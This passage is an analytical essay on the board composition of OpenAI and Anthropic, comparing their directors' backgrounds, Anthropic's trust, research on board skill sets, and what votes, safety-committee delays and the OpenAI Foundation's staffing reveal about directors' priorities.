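OpenAI and Anthropic both recruited a physician who had developed drugs, an executive from a famous consumer internet company, a financier before a planned listing, a national security expert and a celebrated economist. We therefore can't learn much from most of this mix about priorities specific to OpenAI. Liddell alone would fit all three explanations, because he filled a gap in finance, had served a president still in power and joined Anthropic's board before the company's listing.

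In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic's trust continued to look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which is close to his 2024 criticism of OpenAI's board.

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in giving outside AI researchers seats on the board that controls the company. It has given seats to two, while Anthropic's three recent board appointees all came from running large businesses or their finances. The difference is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an AI researcher, though he can't provide an independent check on his own decisions.

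The two companies also placed their other specialists differently. Anthropic's counterparts to OpenAI's general and economist sit on a trust that chooses directors and advises the company, and they hold no shares in it. At OpenAI, such people became directors, and most of them also govern the business. OpenAI's specialists therefore have more direct power over their company than Anthropic's trustees do, but they are closer to its commercial interests. However, Anthropic's co-founders hold just over half of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz concluded that they could overrule the trust with the employees' support.

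Anthropic is only one competitor, so the sample is small. It is also not a fully independent comparison, because people who left OpenAI founded it and both companies have recruited from the same American elite while preparing to sell shares. A wider comparison might show that all large technology companies now choose directors like these, or that only AI companies do.

### Does a wide range of skills make a better board?

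This question is easier to study in listed American companies, which since 2010 have had to disclose the experience, qualifications or skills that led them to choose each director. *Director skill sets* (Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren, 2018) used these disclosures to compare boards. It found that boards differed mainly in how varied their directors' skills were, and that companies performed better when their directors had more skills in common.

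When a board has only one expert in each field, nobody else can tell whether that expert is wrong. From the Safety and Security Committee's reorganisation in mid-September 2024 until September 2026, Kolter's colleagues on it were a general, a lawyer and an internet entrepreneur. They could ask him sensible questions, but none of them could repeat his analysis. Christiano's arrival gave the committee two researchers who can disagree with each other on technical grounds, which may be more valuable than adding another field.

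The study measured companies' performance for shareholders, so it doesn't show which board would best protect a public mission. The association it found also may not be causal, because successful companies may attract similar directors.

Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) found in *Financial expertise of directors* that companies raised more outside money after commercial bankers joined their boards, but that most of the extra money went to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. Companies with investment bankers on their boards had larger bond issues and made worse acquisitions. The researchers suspected that some directors were serving their banks' interests as well as the company's.

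OpenAI differs from those companies because it plans to spend more money than it has. But the study shows that a director's background can change what a company does, and not always for the better. This gives some support to the critics' worry about financiers with other interests in OpenAI's business.

### Backgrounds compared with behaviour

People who judged OpenAI's directors by their careers have often been wrong. Summers publicly supported Altman throughout, although Microsoft's president had thought him too unpredictable to trust with Altman's future. Nakasone criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, after Edward Snowden had expected him to serve the government's interests. Simo, who looked like an independent outsider in 2024, was working for Altman the following year.

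Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing a few people to make such important decisions is a gamble on their character. He was talking about Anthropic's trustees, but the point applies equally to OpenAI's board. The achievements listed in directors' biographies are weak evidence of whether they will defy a popular chief executive when billions of dollars depend on it.

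Directors' votes would be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than their backgrounds, but OpenAI has disclosed very few. The most important decision of these years was the recapitalization, and OpenAI said the board unanimously approved its terms in October 2025. OpenAI had negotiated with two attorneys general for almost a year, so the directors may have settled their disagreements before the vote, as boards often do. The unanimous vote is equally consistent with a board that pushed hard for the nonprofit and one that accepted what management wanted.

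The interim board's unanimous decision to keep Altman is even weaker evidence about the new directors, because it came before they joined. The two delays that Kolter's committee formally requested reveal more, because they show that at least some directors were willing to slow the business for safety. We don't know who argued for the delays or how much they set the business back.

Directors' influence is harder to trace than their votes, and the most prominent directors may not be the ones who speak most or control the agenda. Management also makes many important decisions before the board does. Stokel-Walker explained that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff advise on a model's risks, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The board can overrule that decision, but its members' expertise matters only if they learn enough in time to do so.

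How the directors use the Foundation's own money and staff may be the clearest evidence of their priorities, because they control both directly. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, or about half a percent of a stake then worth close to $200 billion. The low percentage is partly understandable, because the Foundation can't easily sell shares in a company that isn't yet listed.

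The Foundation's choice of staff is harder to excuse. It hired well-qualified people to give money away, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads its work on helping society withstand the risks of AI. But by September 2026 it had no chief executive and still no known staff to oversee OpenAI Group, although the directors could have demanded such staff from the company.
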